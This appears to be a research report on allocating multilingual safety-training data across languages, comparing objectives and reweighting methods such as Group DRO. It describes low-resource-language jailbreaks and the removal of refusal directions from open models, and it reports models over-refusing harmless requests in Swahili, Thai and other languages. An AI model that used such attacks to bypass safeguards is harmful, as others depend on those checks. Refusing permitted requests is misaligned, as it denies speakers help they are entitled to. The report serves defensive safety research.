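The best argument for the worst-group objective is that someone who wants help building a weapon can translate the request into whichever language works. The number of people who speak that language doesn't matter, because the victims may live anywhere. If the attacker makes one attempt in the weakest language, the chance of success is the maximum risk, which the worst-group split cuts from 9.6% to 4.8%. The argument applies to even the smallest language that the model understands.

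The advantage nearly disappears if the attacker tries every language. Suppose that failures in the three languages are independent. The chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − (1 − r_A)(1 − r_B)(1 − r_C)

which comes to 14.1% under the average-case split and 13.8% under the worst-group one. The split with the lowest equal-weight average does better than both, at 11.7%. When the risks are small, the chance of at least one success is close to their sum, and minimising the sum is the same as minimising the equal-weight average.

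If instead every request that works in A or B also works in C, an attacker gains nothing by trying A or B, and only the maximum risk matters. The GPT-4 results from Deng and colleagues fall somewhere between these cases. An attacker who could choose any language did much better than one limited to a typical low-resource language, so many prompts must have worked in some languages and failed in others. A developer worried about determined attackers should probably lower the risk in many weak languages, not just the weakest.

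Attackers also have other options. If a disguised English request works 15% of the time, cutting the risk in C from 10% to 5% does little to stop someone who knows the disguise. If people can download the model, they can remove its refusals altogether. The argument from attackers is therefore strongest for a closed model that already resists attacks well in English.

Even the worst-group split isn't nearly safe enough for the most dangerous requests. An attacker with a 4.8% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Lowering the chance per attempt to 1% or less in all three languages would take 210,000 examples, more than twenty times the budget. It seems better to treat the severe categories separately, with a low ceiling on risk in every language the model understands and safeguards beyond training, and to divide the data for everyday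 harms mainly by how many users each language has.

### What fairness adds

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are justified only if they benefit the worst-off. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Someone who didn't know whether she would grow up speaking English or Yoruba would have good reason to insist on protection for Yoruba speakers.

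It is less clear how much protection she should insist on. The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the arrangement with the best average. In the example, that person would accept an average risk of 2.5%, with a small chance of facing 9.6%, over a guaranteed 4.8%. Rawls meant his principle for a society's main institutions, not for small-scale decisions, so it supports the worst-group objective only by analogy.

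There is also a simpler fairness argument. Speakers of the worst-served languages often get worse translation, search and speech recognition too, and they had no say in how little text there is on the web in their language. A developer who sells them the same product arguably owes them a minimum level of safety, even if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. This supports a ceiling on risk more directly than it supports minimising the maximum risk, because the duty is to make the product acceptably safe, not to keep reducing risk in the worst-served language however much of the budget that takes.

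Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, without giving the worst-off absolute priority. A developer can express this by raising each risk to a power k before averaging:

minimise Σ w_g r_g^k

With k = 1 this objective is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the worst-group objective. The best split makes n_g proportional to (w_g · b_g^k)^(1/(1+ak)). For k = 2, the three languages get 2,757, 3,295 and 2,948 examples. The average risk is 2.6%, and C's risk is 7.4%. In this example, a mild preference for worse-served languages is enough to justify a nearly equal split, even though C has one fourteenth as many users as A.

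Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, used a similar risk formula to derive the best split for a weighted mix of average and maximum risk. In their solution, extra data goes to groups that are small relative to how hard they are to learn. With equal weight on the average and the maximum, the split in the three-language example is 1,764, 1,447 and 5,789, which gives an average risk of 3.2% and a maximum of 5.3%. B and C both get extra weight because protecting C alone would leave B as the worst-served language.

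No formula determines how to weigh average risk against the risk in the worst-served language. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) tests a family of designs that mix the two goals. It often finds a real trade-off and concludes that designers have to decide how much average benefit they would give up for the worst-off. It suggests leaning towards the worst-off in high-consequence decisions such as credit and criminal justice. Dangerous advice from a chatbot can be at least as consequential as those decisions, though most harmful requests probably aren't.

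### When more data can't fix the worst language

The worst-group objective fails badly if some of the risk in a language remains however many examples it gets. Suppose that C has a floor of 10 percentage points:

r_C = 0.10 + 4 · n_C^(−1/2)

For example, the model may understand C too poorly to recognise many dangerous requests, and safety examples may not help with that. The formulas for A and B stay the same, and there is no transfer.

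The average-case split doesn't change, because the floor adds the same amount to C's risk under every split. Under that split, C's risk is now 19.6% and the average over users is 3.0%. The worst-group objective still requires equal risks, so it moves nearly all the examples to C (8,755, compared with 196 in B and 49 in A). The risk is then 14.3% in all three languages.

The developer could have kept the earlier worst-group split of 429, 1,714 and 6,857, which leaves the risk at 14.8% in C and 4.8% in the other two languages. Moving another 1,898 examples to C lowers its risk by about half a percentage point and raises the risk in the other two by more than nine. Few people who care about the worst-off would want that change. If more data didn't lower C's risk at all, the whole budget could go to C without helping anyone.

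Training methods that pursue this objective can make the same mistake automatically. Group DRO, for example, keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) explain that in speech recognition, a language whose loss stays high can therefore take all the weight from the others. In their experiments, Group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish because its long recordings inflated the loss, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best.

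A floor in the measured risk may come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of safe answers in C as unsafe, C's measured attack success rate can't fall much below 5%, however well the training works. The worst-group objective would then direct more of the budget to C because of errors that training can't fix.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimax regret, which subtracts from each group's risk the lowest risk achievable for that group and then minimises the largest remainder. In one of their examples, a developer must use the same estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, for two groups. One group's value is always 0.1, while the other's is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The worst-case rule selects 0.6 because this slightly reduces the random group's large and mostly unavoidable error, from 0.29 to 0.26.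 Minimax regret selects 0.3, which keeps the predictable group's error at 0.04 rather than 0.25.

For the three languages, subtracting C's floor of 10 points restores the split of 429, 1,714 and 6,857. This is a clear improvement, but it requires knowing the floor. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the subtraction as removing each group's intrinsic difficulty to make the groups comparable. A language's difficulty, however, may come from poor pretraining or a bad tokenizer, which the developer could fix, and subtracting it would hide the problem and make a dangerous model look fair.

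Minimax regret can also lead to a bad choice when the floors are known. In a second example from Agarwal and Zhang, model A has a risk of 0.5 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, while model B has risks of just above 0.5 and 0.4. Model C is perfect for the first group and useless for the second. Because a perfect score is possible for the first group, minimax regret selects A, which does very slightly better than B there but leaves the second group at 0.9. The plain worst-case rule selects B, surely the better choice.

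Minimising the mean risk of the worst two languages avoids the collapse without any estimate of the floor. C is always among the worst two, so its floor only adds a constant, and the split stays at 728, 2,911 and 5,361. The risks are 3.7% in A and B and 15.5% in C. Compared with the worst-group split, risk is 1.2 points higher in C and more than ten points lower in A and B. The protection weakens if there are many unteachable languages, since they could fill all K places in a worst-K average, and the objective would then give no weight to smaller problems in other languages.

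Ceilings address the problem differently, by letting a developer see when a target is out of reach. With the floor in place, getting C down to 15% takes 6,400 examples and getting it to 12% takes 40,000, but no number of examples gets it to 10%. A developer who finds this in a pilot can set a separate, reachable ceiling for C, put the rest of the budget into A and B, and look for another way to protect C's speakers, such as better pretraining in their language.

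## Which methods for setting language shares have been tried?

After choosing an objective, a developer needs a procedure for turning it into language shares. Some procedures fix the shares before training, and others adjust them during training. Developers have used fixed rules in multilingual pretraining for years. Adaptive methods have helped in some experiments on speech, images and mathematics but done serious damage in others. Nobody seems to have published a test of an adaptive method on refusal training across languages, so the case for using one rests on results from these other areas.

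### Fixed rules

Proportional sampling gives each language the same share of training as it has of the available data. Equal sampling gives every language the same share. Temperature sampling covers the range in between. If p_g is the share of the data in language g, its share of training is

q_g = p_g^(1/τ) / Σ_h p_h^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all languages. A temperature τ of 1 gives the proportional split, and raising τ moves the shares towards equality. (The exponent that Blasi and colleagues applied to numbers of speakers plays the role of 1/τ here.) Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, list the temperatures of eight multilingual models, which all lie between 1.43 and 3.33. One of the eight, mmBERT, raised its temperature in steps during training.

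At high temperatures, a language with little data gets a large share, which it can fill only by repeating that data. *UniMax* proposes equal shares with a cap of N repeats. The algorithm starts with the language that has the least data and works upwards, each time dividing the remaining budget equally among the languages that don't yet have a share. A language gets that equal share unless filling it would mean repeating its data more than N times. In that case it gets exactly N times its data, and the rest of the share stays in the budget for the remaining languages.

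Suppose that languages A, B and C have 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 examples, and that training has room for 30,000. With N = 4, UniMax begins with C. An equal share would be 10,000, which would repeat C's data ten times, so C gets 4,000. A and B then get 13,000 each, which is well under four times B's data.

| Rule | Training examples in A / B / C | Times each C example appears |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (τ = 1) | 27,000 / 2,700 / 300 | 0.3 |
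| Temperature, τ = 1.43 | 24,140 / 4,820 / 1,040 | 1.0 |
| Temperature, τ = 3.33 | 17,050 / 8,540 / 4,410 | 4.4 |
| UniMax, N = 4 | 13,000 / 13,000 / 4,000 | 4 |
| Equal | 10,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 10 |

Real imbalances are far larger. In mC4, a web collection that many multilingual models have used, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. *UniMax* calculates that a model trained on a trillion tokens with τ = 3.33 would see the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. Heavy repetition makes a model memorise the text and predict new text less well, and this effect grew with model size. After the same length of training, the smallest of three models showed no obvious overfitting in Yoruba, while the largest clearly did.

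Most of the examples a safety developer needs don't exist yet, so the developer can avoid the repeats by writing new ones. But the formula still needs a "size" for each language. With τ = 3.33, Danish gets about four times as many examples as Amharic if size means words in *FineWeb2*, and less than half as many if it means speakers. The choice of measure can easily matter more than the temperature.

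### How the rules did in pretraining

*UniMax* reports that models trained with its method answered questions better than those trained with temperature sampling at every model size tested. Newer results are less favourable to UniMax. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a small model built mainly for Russian and English, compared four rules by training on about 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

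| Rule | English | German | Arabic | Bulgarian | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Temperature, τ = 1.43 | 7.47 | 7.82 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Temperature, τ = 3.33 | 8.42 | 8.34 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, N = 6 | 8.68 | 8.72 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

Temperature sampling worked as intended, improving results in the smaller languages while worsening them in the larger ones. The mild setting seems a good trade-off, since English got 0.1 points worse while Bulgarian and the low-resource language each got 0.3 points better. UniMax gave the worst result of the four in English and German and barely changed the other languages. The paper's text credits UniMax with helping low-resource languages, but these figures don't show it. The developers kept proportional sampling because they cared most about the large languages.

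Foroutan and colleagues trained models on up to 400 languages, always with 40% English and a total of 100 billion tokens. When the other languages had their natural (proportional) shares, average prediction loss stayed about the same as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400. With temperature sampling at τ = 3.3, it rose by up to about 0.1. The researchers attribute this rise mostly to noisy web text in the smallest languages, which temperature sampling repeats. The losses are averaged over groups of languages, so gains in the smallest ones might not show.

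All of these experiments measure language skill, and Foroutan and colleagues say they couldn't test post-training. The noise problem probably carries over to unchecked machine translations, which are worse in the very languages that a high temperature favours, but it may not carry over to safety examples that a fluent speaker has checked.

Another weakness of the fixed rules is that they depend on how much data or how many speakers a language has, and neither reliably predicts where a model is unsafe. This matters more for safety than for pretraining. For Olmo, any of these rules based on web text would give Danish at least as many examples as Albanian, although the model is much less safe in Albanian.

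One alternative is to try many mixes on a small model and train the large model on the best one. Chen and colleagues explain that this works only if the mixes rank in roughly the same order on both. The order differed in the refusal experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues, where the twelve-language mix came last on the 8B model and first on the 70B one. Those were single runs, but they are a warning against choosing shares on a small model.

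### Group DRO, step by step

Group DRO pursues the worst-group objective directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Each language has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. After measuring the loss L_g in each language, the algorithm updates the weights:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

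It then takes a training step in which each language's loss counts in proportion to its weight. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. The table shows two updates with invented losses and η = 0.5, far larger than the values used in practice.

| | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Loss at first update | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight after first update | 23% | 29% | 48% |
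| Loss at second update | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Weight after second update | 17% | 25% | 58% |

For the first update, the algorithm multiplies Yoruba's weight by e^1.0, Hindi's by e^0.5 and English's by e^0.25, which gives 0.906, 0.550 and 0.428. It then divides each by their total, 1.884, to get the new weights. The model now trains more on Yoruba than on either other language, so Yoruba's loss falls and English gets slightly worse. Yoruba still has the highest loss, so its weight rises again.

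The weights accumulate every past gap in loss. After two updates, Yoruba's weight is e^(0.5 × (1.5 + 1.0)), or about 3.5, times that of English. If the gap then stayed at 1.0 for ten more updates, the ratio would be about 500. A language with a risk floor can take up all of training in this way, as the last section described.

Group DRO changes how much existing examples count but adds no new ones, so it can't make up for a set of Yoruba examples that is too small. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem on MultiNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They divided 206,175 training examples into six groups, the smallest with 1,521. When models were trained to near-perfect accuracy on the training data, ordinary training got 65.7% of new examples right in the worst group, and Group DRO got 66.4%. Both models had memorised the training set, so the training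 loss was near zero in every group, leaving Group DRO almost no loss to reweight.

Stopping training early fixed this. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with Group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 1.4 points lower with Group DRO. Sampling every group equally did not work here. In a broader search over settings, it reached 64.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. On two image tasks, however, equal sampling recovered most of the benefit of Group DRO.

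Safety fine-tuning could easily hit the same problem. A model that passes several times over 173 Yoruba examples may memorize those refusals and still comply with new harmful requests in Yoruba. Its training loss in Yoruba would be low, so Group DRO would shift weight to other languages. Measuring the losses on held-out examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. This compensates for small groups' tendency to do worse on new data, and in one image task it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. A language with 173 examples would get an addition about four times as large as one with 2,889. If C is too large, the bigger groups do worse.

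### Losses in different languages aren't comparable

Group DRO works only if a higher loss means worse performance. Bartelds and colleagues showed that it can fail badly when this condition doesn't hold. They trained two speech-recognition models on five sets of six languages, usually with one hour of recordings per language, and repeated two of the sets with more data, for a total of 14 comparisons. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error on the worst-performing language in seven comparisons and the average error in all 14.

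Long recordings have inflated losses, as mentioned earlier, and languages also differ in how much of their loss training can remove. In one run the researchers followed closely, Group DRO put nearly all the weight on a single language for long stretches.

Text has a similar problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model assigns the same probability to a refusal in English and to its Amharic translation, so that each has a total loss of 20. If the tokenizer splits the English into 20 tokens and the Amharic into 60, the average loss per token is 1.0 in English and 0.33 in Amharic. Group DRO would then favour English, although the model is equally likely to refuse in both languages. Using the total loss instead would favour Amharic if its answers were simply longer.

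The correction from Bartelds and colleagues, called CTC-DRO, has two parts. It computes each language's loss over batches with about the same total length of audio. It also divides the loss in the update by the language's current weight plus a constant α:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g / (q_g + α)) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h / (q_h + α))

A language that already has a large weight therefore gains more slowly. If the losses stop changing, the weights settle where q_g + α is proportional to L_g, as long as every weight stays above zero. With the earlier invented losses of 0.6 for English, 0.9 for Hindi and 1.6 for Yoruba, plain Group DRO would eventually give Yoruba all the weight. With α = 0.1, the corrected weights settle at 15% for English, 28% for Hindi and 57% for Yoruba. A larger α brings the result closer to plain Group DRO, and with α = 1 Yoruba gets 92% and English nothing.

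The next table shows three of the 14 comparisons. The error is the number of wrong, missing or added characters as a percentage of the correct transcript's length, so it can exceed 100%.

| Model and worst language | Measure | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, Southern Min | Worst language | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| | Average | 23.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| MMS with more data, Cantonese | Worst language | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 |
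| | Average | 19.5 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| MMS, Japanese | Worst language | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
| | Average | 26.0 | 29.2 | 24.3 |

CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 comparisons and the lowest average error in 13. Both parts of the correction mattered. Removing the damping from the Japanese run raised the worst-language error from 57.5% to 102.1% and the average from 24.3% to 97.9%. Removing the length matching raised the worst-language error to 84.6%.

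This is the best evidence that an adaptive method can help the worst-served language without hurting the rest, but the gains shrank with more languages. With 18 languages and equal data, CTC-DRO cut the worst-language error by only about 9% relative to ordinary training. A developer with 60 languages should expect a smaller reduction than the headline 47%. The damping also only limits the harm from misleading losses, since it doesn't distinguish a language that needs more training from one whose loss will never fall.

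### Difficulty levels and dialects as groups

With reinforcement learning, developers can also adapt the shares based on how often the model succeeds, instead of on its loss over written answers. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies Group DRO to mathematics. Its main method groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and moves problems between groups as the model improves.

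The method guards against collapse in several ways. It tracks a running average of each group's loss, so one noisy batch has little effect, and it limits how large the scores can get. It also divides a fraction γ of the weight equally among all groups. With ten groups and γ = 0.1, for example, no group's weight can fall below 1%.

Panaganti and colleagues ran what they call a toy study on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model trained in the ordinary way solved 33.9% of problems in its worst group on the first attempt. A simpler version of Group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups. The protected version reached 39.6% and spread its weights over about 24 groups. The simpler version therefore achieved most of the gain despite the collapse. For their larger experiments, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they report overall gains instead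 of worst-group results.

The model normally makes four attempts at every problem. The researchers also tested a second method, which keeps that average but gives more attempts to groups with more variable outcomes. They derive a rule that makes a group's number of attempts proportional to the square root of its variance. Across the three model sizes, this method raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight tries by 9% to 11% in relative terms, about as much as changing the weights did.

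By rough analogy, a language with an attack success rate of 50% would get about 3.6 times as many attempts per prompt in refusal training as one with a rate of 2%. The weakest languages might first need some written examples that teach the model to refuse occasionally. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, so if the model complies every time, there is no better answer to reinforce, and giving that language more weight wouldn't help.

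Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran the test closest to multilingual safety in *Not Safe for All*. They trained a small classifier to flag unsafe prompts before they reach an image generator. Another model rewrote the standard American English prompts in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Jamaican English. The researchers kept the total number of training prompts fixed and varied the share in standard English. They treated each of the 12 combinations of variety and label (safe or unsafe) as a group, and ran every setting with 10 random seeds.

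| Training data and method | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only, ordinary training | 68.2 | 17.3 |
| 99.5% standard English, ordinary training | 84.6 | 19.7 |
| 99.5% standard English, equal sampling of groups | 90.8 | 16.6 |
| 99.5% standard English, Group DRO | 91.5 | 17.2 |
| 99% standard English, ordinary training | 99.5 | 1.0 |
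| Equal data in all six varieties, ordinary training | 99.95 | 0.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that Group DRO helped because it sampled the groups equally, and that its worst-group loss added almost nothing. The 0.7-point difference between Group DRO and equal sampling alone is too small to mean anything. The six-point gain from equal sampling is also uncertain, because its standard error is about eight points if the runs are independent.

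Including some dialect data had a much clearer effect. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so a 1% share is about 42 dialect prompts, or roughly four per dialect and label. That nearly removed the problem, and the choice of method then hardly mattered. This is encouraging for equal splits that give each language only a few examples, but the task was unusually easy. The dialects are close to standard English, and the classifier could partly rely on differences in style because the safe prompts came from photo captions and the unsafe ones from a separate risk benchmark. Four examples per label would probably help less with Amharic.

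Almost all the errors were harmless dialect prompts that the classifier flagged as unsafe, so a developer who set the weights using attack success alone would not have identified a worst-served dialect.

### Moving a budget towards observed failures

A developer can also keep the training algorithm the same and change the data between training runs. *MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B, dividing a budget of one million tokens among examples of three behaviours: refusing harmful requests over several turns of conversation, answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and following precise instructions. The procedure would also work with languages in place of behaviours.

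In each round, the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the current mix and tests it. A software agent then reads a breakdown of the failures and proposes the next mix, setting the three main shares and choosing which types of example to favour within each. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

| Round | Shares: safety / harmless / instructions | Safety score | Harmless-request score | Instruction score |
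|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

Safety improved even as the share of safety data fell from 50% to 35%. The main shares then stayed fixed, yet the safety score dropped by half a point in round 3, which Dou and Yang attribute to concentrating too heavily on the hardest types of example. The score recovered in round 4, when the agent put back some easy safety examples and cut the most extreme harmless ones. A developer who devoted a language's examples to the model's worst failures in that language might make the same mistake.

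Their explanation is plausible, but they trained each mix only once, so some of the swing between rounds could be chance. Because the procedure acts on each round's worst results, it is vulnerable to the noisy estimates described earlier. The agent had plenty of test items for each of its three kinds of data, but with 60 languages it would often respond to scores that were low only by chance.

On separate tests, the final mix did well overall but was not the safest. The original model gave unsafe answers to between 51% and 91% of attacks across three tests. After training on the final mix, the rates were 15%, 26% and 63%. A random mix of the same size gave lower rates on all three, at 1%, 21.5% and 17%. However, the model trained on it refused 18% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 5.2% for the final mix, and followed instructions much less well. One random mix is a weak comparison,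 and a sensible fixed split might have done as well as the search.

The budget in this experiment also covers only the tokens in each training run. The agent drew on an existing pool of more than 80,000 segments, so it could change the mix without buying new data. A developer who has to pay for Yoruba examples before training on them would have to buy more examples to correct a bad round. It would make more sense to spend part of the money on an equal split among languages, test the model, and spend the rest where more examples seem to be needed.

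### A direct test

Some methods come close to adaptive refusal training across languages. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe an earlier method called Group Robust Preference Optimization, which computes a separate DPO loss for each group and trains against the worst weighting of those losses:

minimise over models the maximum over q of Σ q_g · L_DPO,g

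Languages could serve as the groups. DPO might make losses easier to compare at the start of training, because the current and original models are then identical and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, in every language. The losses could still diverge later for reasons unrelated to safety, such as longer answers or more tokens per word. Xu and colleagues guard against a change in what users prefer without dividing the data into groups, and their tests vary the scoring goal rather than the language.

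MPO trains for safety across languages but doesn't set language shares. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* explains that MPO measures the gap between the model's reward for a safe answer and its reward for an unsafe one, then trains the model to match a dominant language's gap in each of the other languages. This gives every language a target without ranking the languages. As described earlier, studies have found conflicting results on how well MPO works.

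The dataset from Krasnodębska and colleagues would make a direct test of adaptive shares cheap. The smallest useful version would train their 70B model, where the mixes differed most, on 2,889 examples in total, in four ways:

| Method | Training data |
|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 English examples |
| Equal split | About 240 examples in each of 12 languages |
| Equal split with damped Group DRO | The same examples, with weights set by losses on held-out examples |
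| Two rounds | 120 examples per language, then about 360 more in each of the four languages with the highest attack success rates |

Comparing the equal split with English alone tests variety against quantity, as proposed earlier. The damped Group DRO run would show whether reweighting existing examples helps, and the two-round run would show whether collecting different examples helps. The final model in the two-round run should be trained from the original model weights, so that the order of training doesn't affect the result.

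If identical runs differ by about two points in a language, five runs per method could be enough to detect a difference of roughly three points between methods. That makes 20 full runs and five short first-round runs, which together need about twice as much training as the single balanced run the researchers have already done.

The requests used to adjust the weights or the second round must be separate from those in the final test, or the adaptive methods will look better than they are. About 200 adjustment requests per language would be enough to find a group of weak languages. The final test should include both harmless and harmful requests, and its results should include how many answers are broken or in the wrong language.

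The twelve languages are all European, and the 70B model already handles them fairly well. Adding Amharic and Yoruba would require new training examples and a fluent speaker to check them, but an adaptive method could help most in these languages. Its losses are also most likely to be misleading there.

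## What does added safety training cost the speakers of a language?

A developer who compares splits by attack success alone will tend to choose the one that makes the model refuse most. Suppose one split has 500 Swahili examples of refusing dangerous requests, and another has 250 of these and 250 Swahili examples of helpful answers to harmless requests. The all-refusal split may well produce the lower attack success rate by teaching the model to refuse anything written in Swahili.

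The best test for this problem is a harmless request that looks harmful, such as one of the harmless twins described earlier or the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Ordinary questions rarely reveal the problem, because even an overcautious model will usually provide something like a soup recipe. Harmful requests can't reveal it, because a model shouldn't give them a helpful answer anyway.

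### Measuring the cost

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used requests of this kind to measure how much helpfulness safety training takes away in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four released models with public copies that lack the refusal direction and so rarely refuse. GPT-5-mini read both answers to each request and chose the more helpful one, under instructions not to reward refusals or moralising. The researchers define the Safety Cost in language L as

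Cost_L = P(the copy gives a more helpful answer than the released model, in language L)

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a cost of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful. The researchers took 100 requests from each of three English collections (XSTest, OR-Bench and the harder OR-Bench-Hard), and GPT-4o translated them. They also calculated a Safety Gain, which is the copy's unsafe rate minus the released model's, in percentage points, on the 315 harmful prompts from Deng and colleagues. The table gives both measures, with averages calculated from the published rates.

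| Model | Cost in English (%) | Average cost in the other five (%) | Gain in English (points) | Average gain in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | 72.1 | 69.5 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that most non-English languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher cost. Their figures support the higher cost much better than the weaker protection. Of the 20 pairings of a model with a non-English language, 13 have a higher cost than English, but only nine of those also have a lower Safety Gain. In six of the nine, the gain is less than three points lower, a difference that could easily be chance with 315 prompts. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, a more accurate conclusion is that speakers of other languages get about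 the same protection at a higher cost.

Most of the costs are below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the released model, even with its refusals counted. Deleting the refusal direction slightly damages a model (Gemma's average on a set of ability tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2), which puts the copy at a disadvantage. The cost in a single language is therefore a poor measure of how much safety training took away. The gap between languages is more informative, provided that the deletion does equal damage in each.

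The researchers checked this with 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger any refusals. On these, the gap between English and the other languages fell from 10.9 points to about zero for Qwen2.5, and from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma. Up to a third of Gemma's gap may therefore come from the deletion. Longer answers also tended to win. Among pairs of similar length, the gap was 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Some of Gemma's gap would probably remain after both corrections, though nobody has applied them together.

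On OR-Bench-Hard, Safety Cost came mostly from outright refusals. Gemma refused 22% of these harmless requests in English, 41% in Thai and 53% in Vietnamese. On the two milder collections, refusal rates were much closer, and the judge more often preferred the copy for giving more usable steps or covering more of the subject. The loss can be trivial. In one example about testing security cameras, both versions answered well, and the copy won because its checklist had 14 items instead of 10. Safety Cost counts shorter checklists and refusals on the same scale, so a developer needs to check what caused a high score before spending money on it.

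A native speaker of English, one of Korean and one of Chinese each re-judged about 100 pairs. When both the speaker and GPT-5-mini picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. No native speaker re-judged pairs in Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese, and the study includes no language with as little text as Amharic or Yoruba.

### When English speakers pay most

Qwen3 is the exception, with a higher cost in English than in any of the other five languages. Yoon and colleagues argue that its safety training doesn't take effect outside English and so costs little there. That seems too strong. Even in Korean, where the Safety Gain was smallest, the unsafe rate was 75.2% for the copy and 10.2% for the released model, compared with 78.7% and 6.7% in English. Perhaps Qwen3 detects clearly dangerous requests in every language but is less cautious with borderline ones outside English. These figures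 are for Qwen3 answering without written-out reasoning. In a second set, apparently with reasoning turned on, the cost was higher in Chinese and Thai than in English.

Since deleting a direction is an imperfect way to undo safety training, the researchers also trained two matched models from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Both were trained on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, divided equally among the six languages. One was also trained on 20,000 more ordinary instructions in those languages, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. Here the Safety Cost is the share of comparisons won by the model without safety data.

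That share was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (The researchers left out Korean because these small models wrote it too badly.) When all the safety data were in English, adding them made answers worse for English speakers but better for speakers of the other languages, although the model had seen fewer instructions in those languages. The safety examples may have been better written than the instructions they replaced.

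These runs agree with the earlier result for Qwen3, which makes it less likely that deleting the refusal direction created the pattern. They can't confirm that safety training reduces helpfulness more in other languages than in English for Gemma and Qwen2.5, because Qwen3 is the one family without that gap. The researchers measured only helpfulness in the matched runs, so it isn't clear how much protection Thai speakers got from the English data.

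### Over-refusal spreads between languages too

Neuwinger and colleagues used safety training data in 44 languages instead of one. This sharply reduced the success of attacks on Olmo-3-7B, but the model also refused more harmless requests, almost entirely in languages other than English. They measured this over-refusal before and after the training, using harmless counterparts of harmful requests. In English it barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%. It rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili, from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian, and from 0.2% to 38.9% in Hungarian. Over-refusal rose in 56 of the 60 languages tested.

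Over-refusal also rose in languages that had no safety examples of their own. Olmo's average rate went from 2.3% to 14.1% in the 16 held-out languages, compared with 2.6% to 22.1% in the 43 non-English training languages. In Icelandic, it rose from 0.8% to 28.7%, so a developer who relies on cross-lingual transfer to protect Icelandic speakers should expect some unwanted refusals to transfer too.

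The same data had nearly the opposite effect on Apertus-8B. Its over-refusal rate fell from 20.8% to 6.2% in English and from 24.0% to 4.8% in French. The rate rose in only eight languages, most of which have little text: Amharic, Basque, Finnish, Irish, Korean, Swahili, Welsh and Yoruba. The largest rise was in Yoruba, from zero to 27.3%, but that figure excludes broken answers and could represent as few as 3 refusals out of 11.

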